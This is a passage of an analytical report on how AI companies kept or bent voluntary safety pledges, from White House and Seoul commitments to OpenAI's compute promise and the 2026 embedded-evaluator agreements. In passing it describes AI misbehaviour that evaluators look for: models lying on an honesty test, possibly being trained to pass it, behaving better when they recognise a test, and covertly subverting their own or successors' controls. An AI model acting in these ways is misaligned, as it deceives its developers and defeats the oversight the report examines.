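They also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. This is almost the same finding, because the Forum's six members were the July signatories without Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, possibly because Microsoft had hired away most of its staff in March 2024. Leaving Inflection aside, nobody can separate the effect of signing early from that of being a large developer with safety staff and a habit of publishing reports. For such companies, many of the promises may have been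 shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, because they required little beyond what the companies would have done anyway.

### Why a high score is not proof of good conduct

The study measures what companies disclose, and their conduct can be better or worse than their disclosures suggest. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't say so scores zero, though it may have good reason to withhold details of its defences that could help a thief.

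A company can also earn a point while acting against the purpose of the promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although according to the study, encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. OpenAI received full marks for testing by simulated attack, but a whistleblower had told the Washington Post that the company rushed through tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, in a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

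Reporters who checked the promises a year later found similar problems. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman says most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report faults, as they had promised, but excluded jailbreaks, tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. The commitments also mention testing whether models can copy themselves. Meta told Transformer it did not test for this specifically but did test for autonomous hacking, which could be considered a precursor.

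### Who published a safety framework on time

The safety frameworks promised at Seoul were due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The table shows where the 16 original signatories stood after that deadline. It is based on *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
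| Published in 2023 or 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver |
| Published in February 2025, around the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft |
| Published only a draft | xAI |
| Published a related document but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind by only a few days, so the summit cannot have caused those three. Five companies that had gone months without a framework published one in February 2025, just as the pledge's deadline arrived, which is better evidence that the pledge had an effect.

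The companies had promised to set risk thresholds as well as publish a document. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that campaigns on corporate AI safety, found that only six of the 16 had fulfilled every part of the commitment. Ten had published a framework or a draft. Meta, for example, published a framework but did not fulfill the whole commitment. The Midas Project gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. It also found the thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

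xAI's draft consisted largely of placeholders, and it published a fuller version in August 2025, six months late, as Gallagher reports. Others took longer. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and urges Mistral to publish a full one. Both were then almost 16 months late. The Seoul text set no penalty for missing the deadline.

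### Releases that critics say broke the rules

A framework is tested when a company wants to release a model that its own rules might hold back. Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, describes three such cases:

| Release | The company's own rule | What happened | The company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | No release if a model lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty | The model scored 71.9%, and xAI released it a week after publishing the rule | The model was designed for coding, so the threshold did not apply |
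| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Models with "High" cybersecurity capability need safeguards against misalignment | OpenAI rated the model "High", but conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were meant for models that can also work alone for long periods |
| Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | New evaluations for any update with "meaningful new capabilities" | It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google published no new risk evaluation | It ran on Gemini 3 Pro, whose evaluations applied, and further tests had confirmed that it was safe |

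xAI's case is the clearest, because the company had chosen both the test and the number. Its answer is also weak. A dishonest coding model is arguably more dangerous than a dishonest chatbot, since it can act on computers as well as talk. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the threshold. That may mean that the rule made xAI improve the model, or that xAI trained the model to pass the test.

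The OpenAI case is harder to judge from outside. OpenAI reads the framework as making the safeguards depend on whether a model can work alone for long periods, but says it has no robust way to evaluate this. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the framework's wording was not ambiguous.

Google's defence became less convincing a week later, when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model, which would mean Google relied on a different model's evaluation for seven days. Google did not confirm this. It may have run the evaluations its framework required without publishing them, in which case it failed to inform the public but did not skip a safety check.

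All three companies defended themselves by arguing about what their rules covered. None said it had decided that competing mattered more than following the rule. Nobody outside the company could settle the dispute before the release, so each company's own interpretation prevailed.

### Computing power for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is the chips and running time that AI research needs). Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team after its two leaders resigned.

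*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said publicly that it had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

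The pledge contained a number and a period but was still remarkably vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest at the end. These readings differ greatly. Suppose OpenAI used 100 units of computing power in the first year and twice as much in each year that followed, making 1,500 units over four years:

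| What the pledge might mean | Units for safety over four years | Share of everything OpenAI used |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all its computing power, as many people understood it | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 80 | 5.3% |
| 20% of one year's 2023 amount, spread over four years | 20 | 1.3% |

If the pledge allowed OpenAI to leave most of the computing power until the end, nobody could prove a breach before the summer of 2027. When US senators asked about the pledge in 2024, OpenAI replied that the 20% had always been meant for safety work across the whole company, not for one team. Staff who had worked on or near the team had not understood it that way. Because the pledge can be read in so many ways, OpenAI can still claim to be keeping it, but the team it created for the purpose did not get the resources to do its work.

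### Model reports that came late

In 2023 Google and the other signatories of the White House commitments promised to publish a report with every significant new model the commitments covered. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a report. About three weeks later it published a short one, which outside experts criticised for containing little about dangerous capabilities. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

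Google said it had tested the model before release. It had labelled the release "experimental" and planned to publish the report when the model became generally available. But anyone could already use the experimental version, so the public was exposed to the model's risks before Google planned to report on them. Google maintains that it honours its commitments.

OpenAI used a similar argument the following month, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said it was not a frontier model. The text of the 2023 commitments gives that defence more support, because they cover only models more powerful than the existing frontier. A company can therefore release many models slightly below the frontier, publish few reports and still keep its promise.

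### A promise to stop competing

The most demanding pledge is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which promises that OpenAI will stop competing with and start helping any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

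No event has yet tested this promise, so it can't be counted as kept or broken. A test would require OpenAI to decide that a rival was ahead, was close to AGI and shared its values. If OpenAI wanted to keep competing, it could deny any of the three. Antitrust law could also stop two leading developers from joining forces. Tech Brew reports that people inside OpenAI say the charter no longer guides the company's behaviour. If they are right, anyone there is less likely to ask whether those conditions have been met.

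### Deployers and the 2024 elections

The best test of deployers is the pledge that 20 technology companies made at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 to help prevent AI-generated fakes from deceiving voters. Seven more companies joined later. The signatories included developers such as OpenAI and Google, but also TikTok, Snap, LinkedIn and X, which mattered mainly because people would see the fakes on their platforms. The accord's eight commitments include attaching information about a file's origin, looking for deceptive content on platforms and telling the public about these efforts, though the companies often promised only to "seek" to do something.

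The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, assessed the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The companies reported a lot of activity, but the accord did not require regular reports or independent checks, so outsiders could not tell how much the companies had done or how well it worked.

Some of the companies' own figures are encouraging. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests to create images of the American candidates in the month before the election. Meta said AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. If that is right, the danger was smaller than the companies had feared, so the pledge was easier to keep.

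X tested the accord more severely in August 2024, when it gave paying users an image generator that readily produced fake pictures of the candidates. The promise bound only X, the deployer, because Black Forest Labs, the German start-up that built the underlying model, had not signed the accord. X's chatbot, Grok, also wrongly told users that the deadline for getting a candidate on the ballot had passed in several states. This did not breach the accord, which covered fake audio, video and images but not text. X began directing users to an official voting website after five state election officials complained.

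### Where the companies stood in mid-2026

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's home page, explains that the researchers had added new indicators, raised the standard for several others and scored some companies for the first time. Individual companies' openness therefore declined less than the averages suggest. IBM came first with 95, although it had not published the framework it promised at Seoul, which was meant to explain when it would stop building a model.

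The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 relates more closely to the pledges. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including their safety frameworks and their testing for dangerous capabilities. The table shows the overall grades beside the two earlier records.

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Seoul framework by the deadline | Safety grade, July 2026 |
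|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | C |
| Google (graded as Google DeepMind) | 77% | Yes | C |
| Meta | 67% | Yes, but incomplete | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Did not sign | No | D- |
| xAI | Did not sign | Draft only | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No | F |

The other two companies, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, signed neither pledge and received a D- and an F. Four companies' grades had fallen since the previous edition, in December 2025, and only Meta's had risen. The panel also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

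The three records agree closely, but they are not fully independent because all rely heavily on what companies publish. The institute also sent the nine companies a survey. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), five answered, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Every company that answered scored higher than all four that did not, although Z.ai beat Alibaba by only 0.01 points. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have given the graders more to give credit for.

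The panel's views are also relevant to the grades. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. That may explain a low grade for Mistral's products, but not its lack of a framework, since Meta published one despite also having released open models.

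### Which promises companies kept

Companies were best at keeping promises to join an organization or to publish something that also served as advertising. All 16 White House signatories had joined a forum on safety standards, and all 16 described their models' capabilities. Companies did worse when a promise required them to reveal weaknesses, give up resources or delay a release. This may be because keeping such promises takes a greater sacrifice, because their wording is vaguer, or because nobody can see whether the company keeps them.

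The promise of public reporting allows the best comparison, because anyone can see whether a report exists and the commitment describes the items it should contain in similar terms. Vagueness and secrecy therefore cannot explain much of the variation in what companies reported. All 16 companies reported capabilities, but only five published safety evaluations and only five published the results of simulated attacks. A list of capabilities helps to sell a model, whereas a safety evaluation costs money and may embarrass the company. The gap is narrower among the large developers, since five of the Forum's six members published safety evaluations, compared with none of the ten other companies. Those ten may have had less to evaluate, but the work was also a heavier burden for companies without large safety teams.

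Some companies broke promises even when anyone could see it. Mistral and Zhipu, for example, went more than a year without publishing a framework. But secrecy probably matters more than the record suggests, because hidden breaches rarely enter it. The public learned that OpenAI had broken its computing pledge only because members of the team resigned and people who feared losing their jobs or shares talked to reporters.

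Precise wording did not ensure compliance either. xAI set a precise limit of 50% on a named test and released a model that exceeded it within a week, though the precision did make the breach easy to demonstrate. Vague wording mostly affected how companies departed from their promises, since it let them reinterpret a rule instead of admitting they had broken it.

How much a pledge demands of a company explains the pattern better than vagueness or secrecy, though there are exceptions. Writing a safety framework takes little work, and xAI got some credit on the day of the deadline for a page of placeholders. Mistral and Zhipu still did not produce one. Future of Life Institute says that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI, and that Chinese companies, including Zhipu, leave the matter to their government's rules. Companies that see little danger and face no penalty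 have little reason to keep a promise, even when doing so is easy.

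## How the promise to admit outside evaluators was carried out

Two rival companies promised on the same day to admit embedded evaluators, and both announced agreements to do so within about two months, which makes this promise easier to track than most. When Altman matched Amodei's commitment on 12 September 2026, he said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

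### What an employee can see

Altman's phrase needs interpreting because some employees, such as salespeople, have no access to the code that trains a model. METR, which went on to work with both companies, offered a sensible reading in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that outsiders studying unreleased models should ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", which would include training code and the company's simulation tools. On this reading, outsiders' access should be compared with that of the company's own safety researchers.

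On 29 September, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, called for outside evaluators to have "employee-equivalent access". Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model shortly before its release misses too much. The company may have been using the model internally for months, during which a misaligned model could sabotage its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo wrote that pre-release testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

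A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described the companies' commitment as covering training, evaluation and deployment. It warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on development decisions.

Even an evaluator who has full access may learn less than the public hopes. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on loss of control, said it was very difficult to make test results informative about anything beyond the test itself. Employee-like access helps because it lets an evaluator read the records of what a model did in ordinary use.

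### A weaker promise to the White House

OpenAI and Anthropic made a second promise about outside evaluators in the White House Accord of 29 September, seventeen days after Altman's reply. The accord commits its six signatories to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by NPR. It also commits them to board oversight, regular meetings on standards, and monitoring what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions.

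A company could satisfy those words, but not Altman's promise, by hiring a firm to read its safety documents for a week. From then on, OpenAI could choose which of its two promises to measure itself against.

### The agreements side by side

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites an earlier Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees were now based at the company.

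METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). It was also finishing a separate study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* covered in November. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the new arrangement as carrying out Amodei's commitment of 12 September.

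OpenAI followed on 16 November, the day California sued it. It named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the internal workings of AI models). Apollo published its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives more of Apollo's terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the commentator who writes as thezvi, quotes others at length and reproduces much of OpenAI's announcement.

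| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | Six | Six | Not stated |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Systems open to them | Tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Code, data, training results and saved versions of models, within agreed questions, models and periods | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, plus selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
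| Speaking with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Only staff whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest names | No rule stated |
| Redaction and publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can criticise them publicly | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |
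| Money and other ties | METR relies on donations and takes no pay, but AI companies give it access to models | Earlier joint research with OpenAI | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Source | Reuters, Clubic, Scripps News | Apollo Research, UA.News, Mowshowitz | Transluce |

Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

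OpenAI's arrangement with METR was less settled. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI "intend[s]" to conduct two assessments with METR and has "preliminarily agreed" to the second, a test of OpenAI's monitoring. The first would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR would choose its own priorities, but only within that run. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

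METR worked with both companies, so its skill and independence cannot explain why Anthropic opened most of its internal tools to METR while OpenAI offered a single training run. METR may have had fewer people to spare for a second company, but the footnote concerns scope, and METR had asked for more.

Goodfire has a different role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to debug and improve models, although it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that helps OpenAI build better models is still an odd choice to assure the public that those models are safe.

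The agreements nevertheless went well beyond what OpenAI had allowed in the summer. After the Hugging Face attack, the company admitted two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit for two days, and later invited them back twice, for six days in all. Together the three had 18 working days, while Apollo's six people will have about 500. The three had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

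### Whom the evaluators may talk to

Critics of OpenAI's terms have focused on the limits on talking to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots," she said. She added that none of the assessors could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system.

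What happened in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack supports her view. An evaluator with a list of approved documents would have had to know about the agents' message board to ask for its records, but one who could read the messages of the staff who let the evaluation continue, or have lunch with them, might have heard about the problem without asking.

OpenAI also limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. Apollo must either get OpenAI's formal confirmation or establish the information independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitoring program had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish that after finding the gap in the logs. Without the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from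 gossip, but it also makes failures harder to report when they are poorly documented.

OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that there is a process for turning what they learn informally into company statements. Its announcement, quoted by ITPro, promised "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work".

Transluce says that its staff who will work on site need OpenAI's approval, and that OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some of the criticism overstates this restriction. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, wrote that Transluce can only speak to researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Screening on-site staff is a more ordinary precaution than that, though it does give OpenAI some say over who examines it.

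### What the evaluators may publish

Transluce accepted the tightest limit on publication. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. Yet a main reason for putting evaluators inside a company is that models can do harm before release. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its developers, the public will not learn this from Transluce's report.

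However, Transluce will give an unredacted version to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. Warning the committee privately may do more good than warning the public, which can't stop a launch, but outsiders would have no way of knowing whether the committee had acted on the warning.

Apollo faces a different difficulty, which comes from the claims it will test. OpenAI wants it to assess whether:

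- training gave models an incentive for subversion, which here means covertly undermining their own or their successors' alignment or controls;
- demanding tests can provoke subversion;
- models have attempted it during internal use;
- models' written reasoning would give it away.

A single example would settle the third question, but without one, Apollo would have to search nearly everything the models had done inside the company to settle it. Suppose OpenAI's records contain five attempts, scattered at random. If Apollo can read a tenth of the records, the chance that it finds none of the five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If it can read half, the chance is 3%. Readers therefore need to know how much Apollo saw to judge how strong the evidence is when it finds nothing. Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", is one of the most important terms in the agreement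 for this reason.

On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale feared Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. It isn't clear that anything had changed since November. Apollo had already mentioned "scoped rules of access" in its first announcement, so the report may just describe the original terms.

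Anthropic's terms look generous compared with these, but redactions can still remove a great deal. For METR's separate study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, the company gave METR internal data and interviews with staff over about 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from explaining its more detailed estimates. "We redacted a lot," wrote Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster.

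His second reason is serious, because a description of what speeds up AI research would be useful to the companies that a pacing agreement is supposed to restrain. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in making the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell why it removed what it did. The October terms should help somewhat, since they limit redactions to categories fixed in advance and let METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

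The redactions left the main finding intact, even though it was awkward for Anthropic. It appeared two months after Amodei called for slower progress, and in the month the company planned to sell shares to the public for the first time.

### Who chooses and who pays

In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported honestly once factories could no longer hire or dismiss them. By that standard, Anthropic and OpenAI have solved only part of the problem, because Anthropic chose METR and OpenAI chose its four assessors. Anthropic does require its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic. METR also has little need for Anthropic's money, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

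METR depends on the companies whose models it evaluates. It cannot study unreleased models unless their developers give it access, and the companies also supply the model usage it relies on for evaluations, research and engineering. A company that disliked a report could decline to renew the arrangement. Nobody has accused METR of softening a finding for this reason, and the November study suggests that it does not.

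Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside large banks. But those examiners work for a public authority, and the bank can't remove them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs described another problem with the comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said that large banks get whole teams of examiners and their processes have been examined for decades, whereas six people at an AI company would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. He wanted Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

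Companies also have a legitimate reason to be cautious with evaluators who work for several of them. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models from METR partly because evaluators may also work with its rivals, although it says it will generally try to share such details when there is a good enough reason. It also separates the team of six from the rest of METR, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

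Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have far less access than METR. The company grants three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators on the middle level receive less information but can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may criticise. Those on the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is on this level.

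Apollo's agreement with OpenAI would probably fall in the middle of that scale, as would Transluce's if Transluce were free to publish on internal models. OpenAI could fairly say that it treats both evaluators better than Anthropic treats SecureBio, but neither gets what Altman promised, which only Anthropic's top level provides.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

By 12 October OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. All three later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak wrote on X that embedded auditing needs real employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the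 company wants to quietly walk back".

OpenAI says the evaluator program has only begun. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expected "to deepen these relationships over time". Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

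These accounts conflict over whether OpenAI is retreating, but neither establishes why it dismissed the three. According to Boise State Public Radio, they voiced their worry about the evaluators after losing their jobs, so this is not evidence that OpenAI dismissed them for speaking up. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, took the firings as proof of the risks of self-policing. He helps AI whistleblowers for a living, so he sees many cases of employers behaving badly, but he is also inclined to interpret a case that way.

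Whatever their reason, the dismissals could affect the evaluations. Outside investigators depend on employees who know where to look, and OpenAI lost one who had already guided two investigators. The remaining staff may also be more careful about what they tell Apollo, particularly since OpenAI decides who is on the list.

### Was there really no standard?

OpenAI's reply about standards is partly right. The industry has no agreed rules for embedded evaluations, and nobody had tried them on this scale before October. A company that starts with a six-week pilot can correct its mistakes before it opens more of its systems. Transluce calls the pilot a first step and says both sides intend to do a more complete assessment, with broader and deeper access, in early 2027.

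But OpenAI had existing terms to draw on. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, had published AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' minimum working conditions, which Transluce will use to document the terms of its pilot. METR had proposed terms for staff interviews and publication. Apollo had set out principles, and noted that some AI companies had published their own. Most importantly, Anthropic had announced its agreement with METR a month earlier. OpenAI could hardly object that evaluators wrote Anthropic's terms for themselves, because a direct competitor had accepted them. It might make that objection to AEF-1, since the Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, also works for Transluce.

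The lack of a standard also doesn't explain the particular limits OpenAI chose. It would explain a short pilot or a small team, but it does less to explain why Apollo needs permission to talk to an engineer who approaches it.

### The other four signatories

Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord, but Altman's promise did not cover them, and Musk's support for Amodei did not commit xAI to admitting outside evaluators. When the Accord appeared, NPR reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators. There is little public evidence of what the other four have done since to meet the clause on auditors. Google has been helping to plan the Standards Authority, which would certify auditors, but that work does not itself give any auditor access to Google.

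The dates that the six companies accepted on 3 December should make the comparison easier. CNA reported two sets of milestones:

| Date | What each company should have done | How easily outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team and engaged an external auditor | Easily, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards and held a meeting of the board committee | Easily for the meeting, with difficulty for the standards |

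All of these are targets in a voluntary agreement, and a company that missed one would probably suffer only embarrassment. Hiring an auditor and holding a meeting are definite events, but setting minimum standards is a looser target, because a company could meet the deadline by writing down what it already does.

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that they had engaged an outside evaluator before anyone set a deadline, so the 31 December date requires the most from the other four companies. They could meet it with very different arrangements, such as admitting six people with laptops and office space or signing a contract with an accounting firm.

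### How the promise became smaller

OpenAI never withdrew Altman's promise. It reached its present position through three statements, each of which asks less of the company than the one before:

| Date in 2026 | The words | What would clearly break them |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | "employee-like access" | Letting evaluators see much less than a comparable employee |
| 29 September | "an independent external auditor or evaluator" | Having no outside evaluator |
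| 16 November | "access to some of the same internal resources our researchers use" | Withholding all of those resources |

By the second and third standards, OpenAI has kept its word. It presented the November agreements as supporting its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz found this plausible. He also noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. Transluce's description of its access is almost enough to determine whether OpenAI kept its word by that first standard, at least for the first phase.

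If the word "phase" means that November's terms are only a beginning, Altman's promise is late but could still be kept. He never set a deadline, so OpenAI could go on deepening access for years without either reaching an employee's level or admitting that it would not. The 2023 computing pledge had the same weakness, because nobody had said how much was due each year.

OpenAI might have promised to admit evaluators without waiting for Anthropic, so its agreements don't prove that matching works. Mowshowitz wrote that no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything, whereas ITPro wrote that political pressure had forced it to act. The company had also just suffered a humiliating failure of control, and it had signed an accord that required some kind of outside evaluator. Any of these could have led to the November agreements even without Altman's reply to Amodei.

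Matching did give outsiders a standard for judging OpenAI. If Altman had made his promise alone, the company could have defined "employee-like" however it wished, and critics could have appealed only to the term's ordinary meaning. But in October Anthropic showed that a leading developer could admit evaluators on much better terms and still go to market. It did so a month before OpenAI announced its own terms, which makes it harder to believe that OpenAI misunderstood the promise. A promise to match is therefore more useful if the first company moves quickly and publishes its terms in detail, though such a promise cannot make the second company follow.

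The two programs may also differ in how much they help with pacing, which was Amodei's reason for admitting evaluators. A company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals are slowing down too. METR's November study measured almost exactly that at Anthropic, though it began before the embedded program and was separate from it. OpenAI's four assessors are assigned to examine subversion, misaligned behaviour, monitoring, and the quality of the company's alignment tests. They may find serious faults in OpenAI's models, but Anthropic would not learn from these assignments how fast OpenAI is moving.

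## Which signals show that a commitment will be kept

Altman and Amodei made nearly the same promise about evaluators in September 2026, and only the agreements that followed showed how much their companies differed. Judging a promise before such agreements exist requires evidence that is more likely to come from a company that intends to keep its word than from one that doesn't. Most public statements don't provide that evidence, because both kinds of company make them.

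### How far one piece of evidence should move a reader

In an invented example, 200 companies make the same pledge and half of them will keep it, so a reader who knows nothing else about a company should be 50% sure that it will. Suppose that 80 of the 100 keepers and 60 of the 100 breakers first make a warm public statement about safety. Of the 140 companies that make the statement, 80 are keepers, so the statement raises the reader's confidence in a company from 50% to 57%. Now suppose that 60 keepers and only 15 breakers carry out some costly act, such as delaying a finished product. Of those 75 companies, 60 are keepers, so the act raises confidence from 50% to 80%.

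| Evidence (invented figures) | Keepers who produce it | Breakers who produce it | Confidence if it appears | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Costly act | 60% | 15% | 80% | 32% |

The act is much better evidence than the statement that a commitment will be kept, even though fewer keepers carry out the act than make the statement. The act is four times as common among keepers as among breakers, while the statement is only 1.3 times as common. A reader multiplies the odds by that ratio, so someone who starts out 20% sure that the commitment will be kept becomes 25% sure after the statement and 50% sure after the act. In Aumann's argument about promises, keepers and breakers are equally likely to make the promise, so the ratio is 1 and the reader learns nothing from it.

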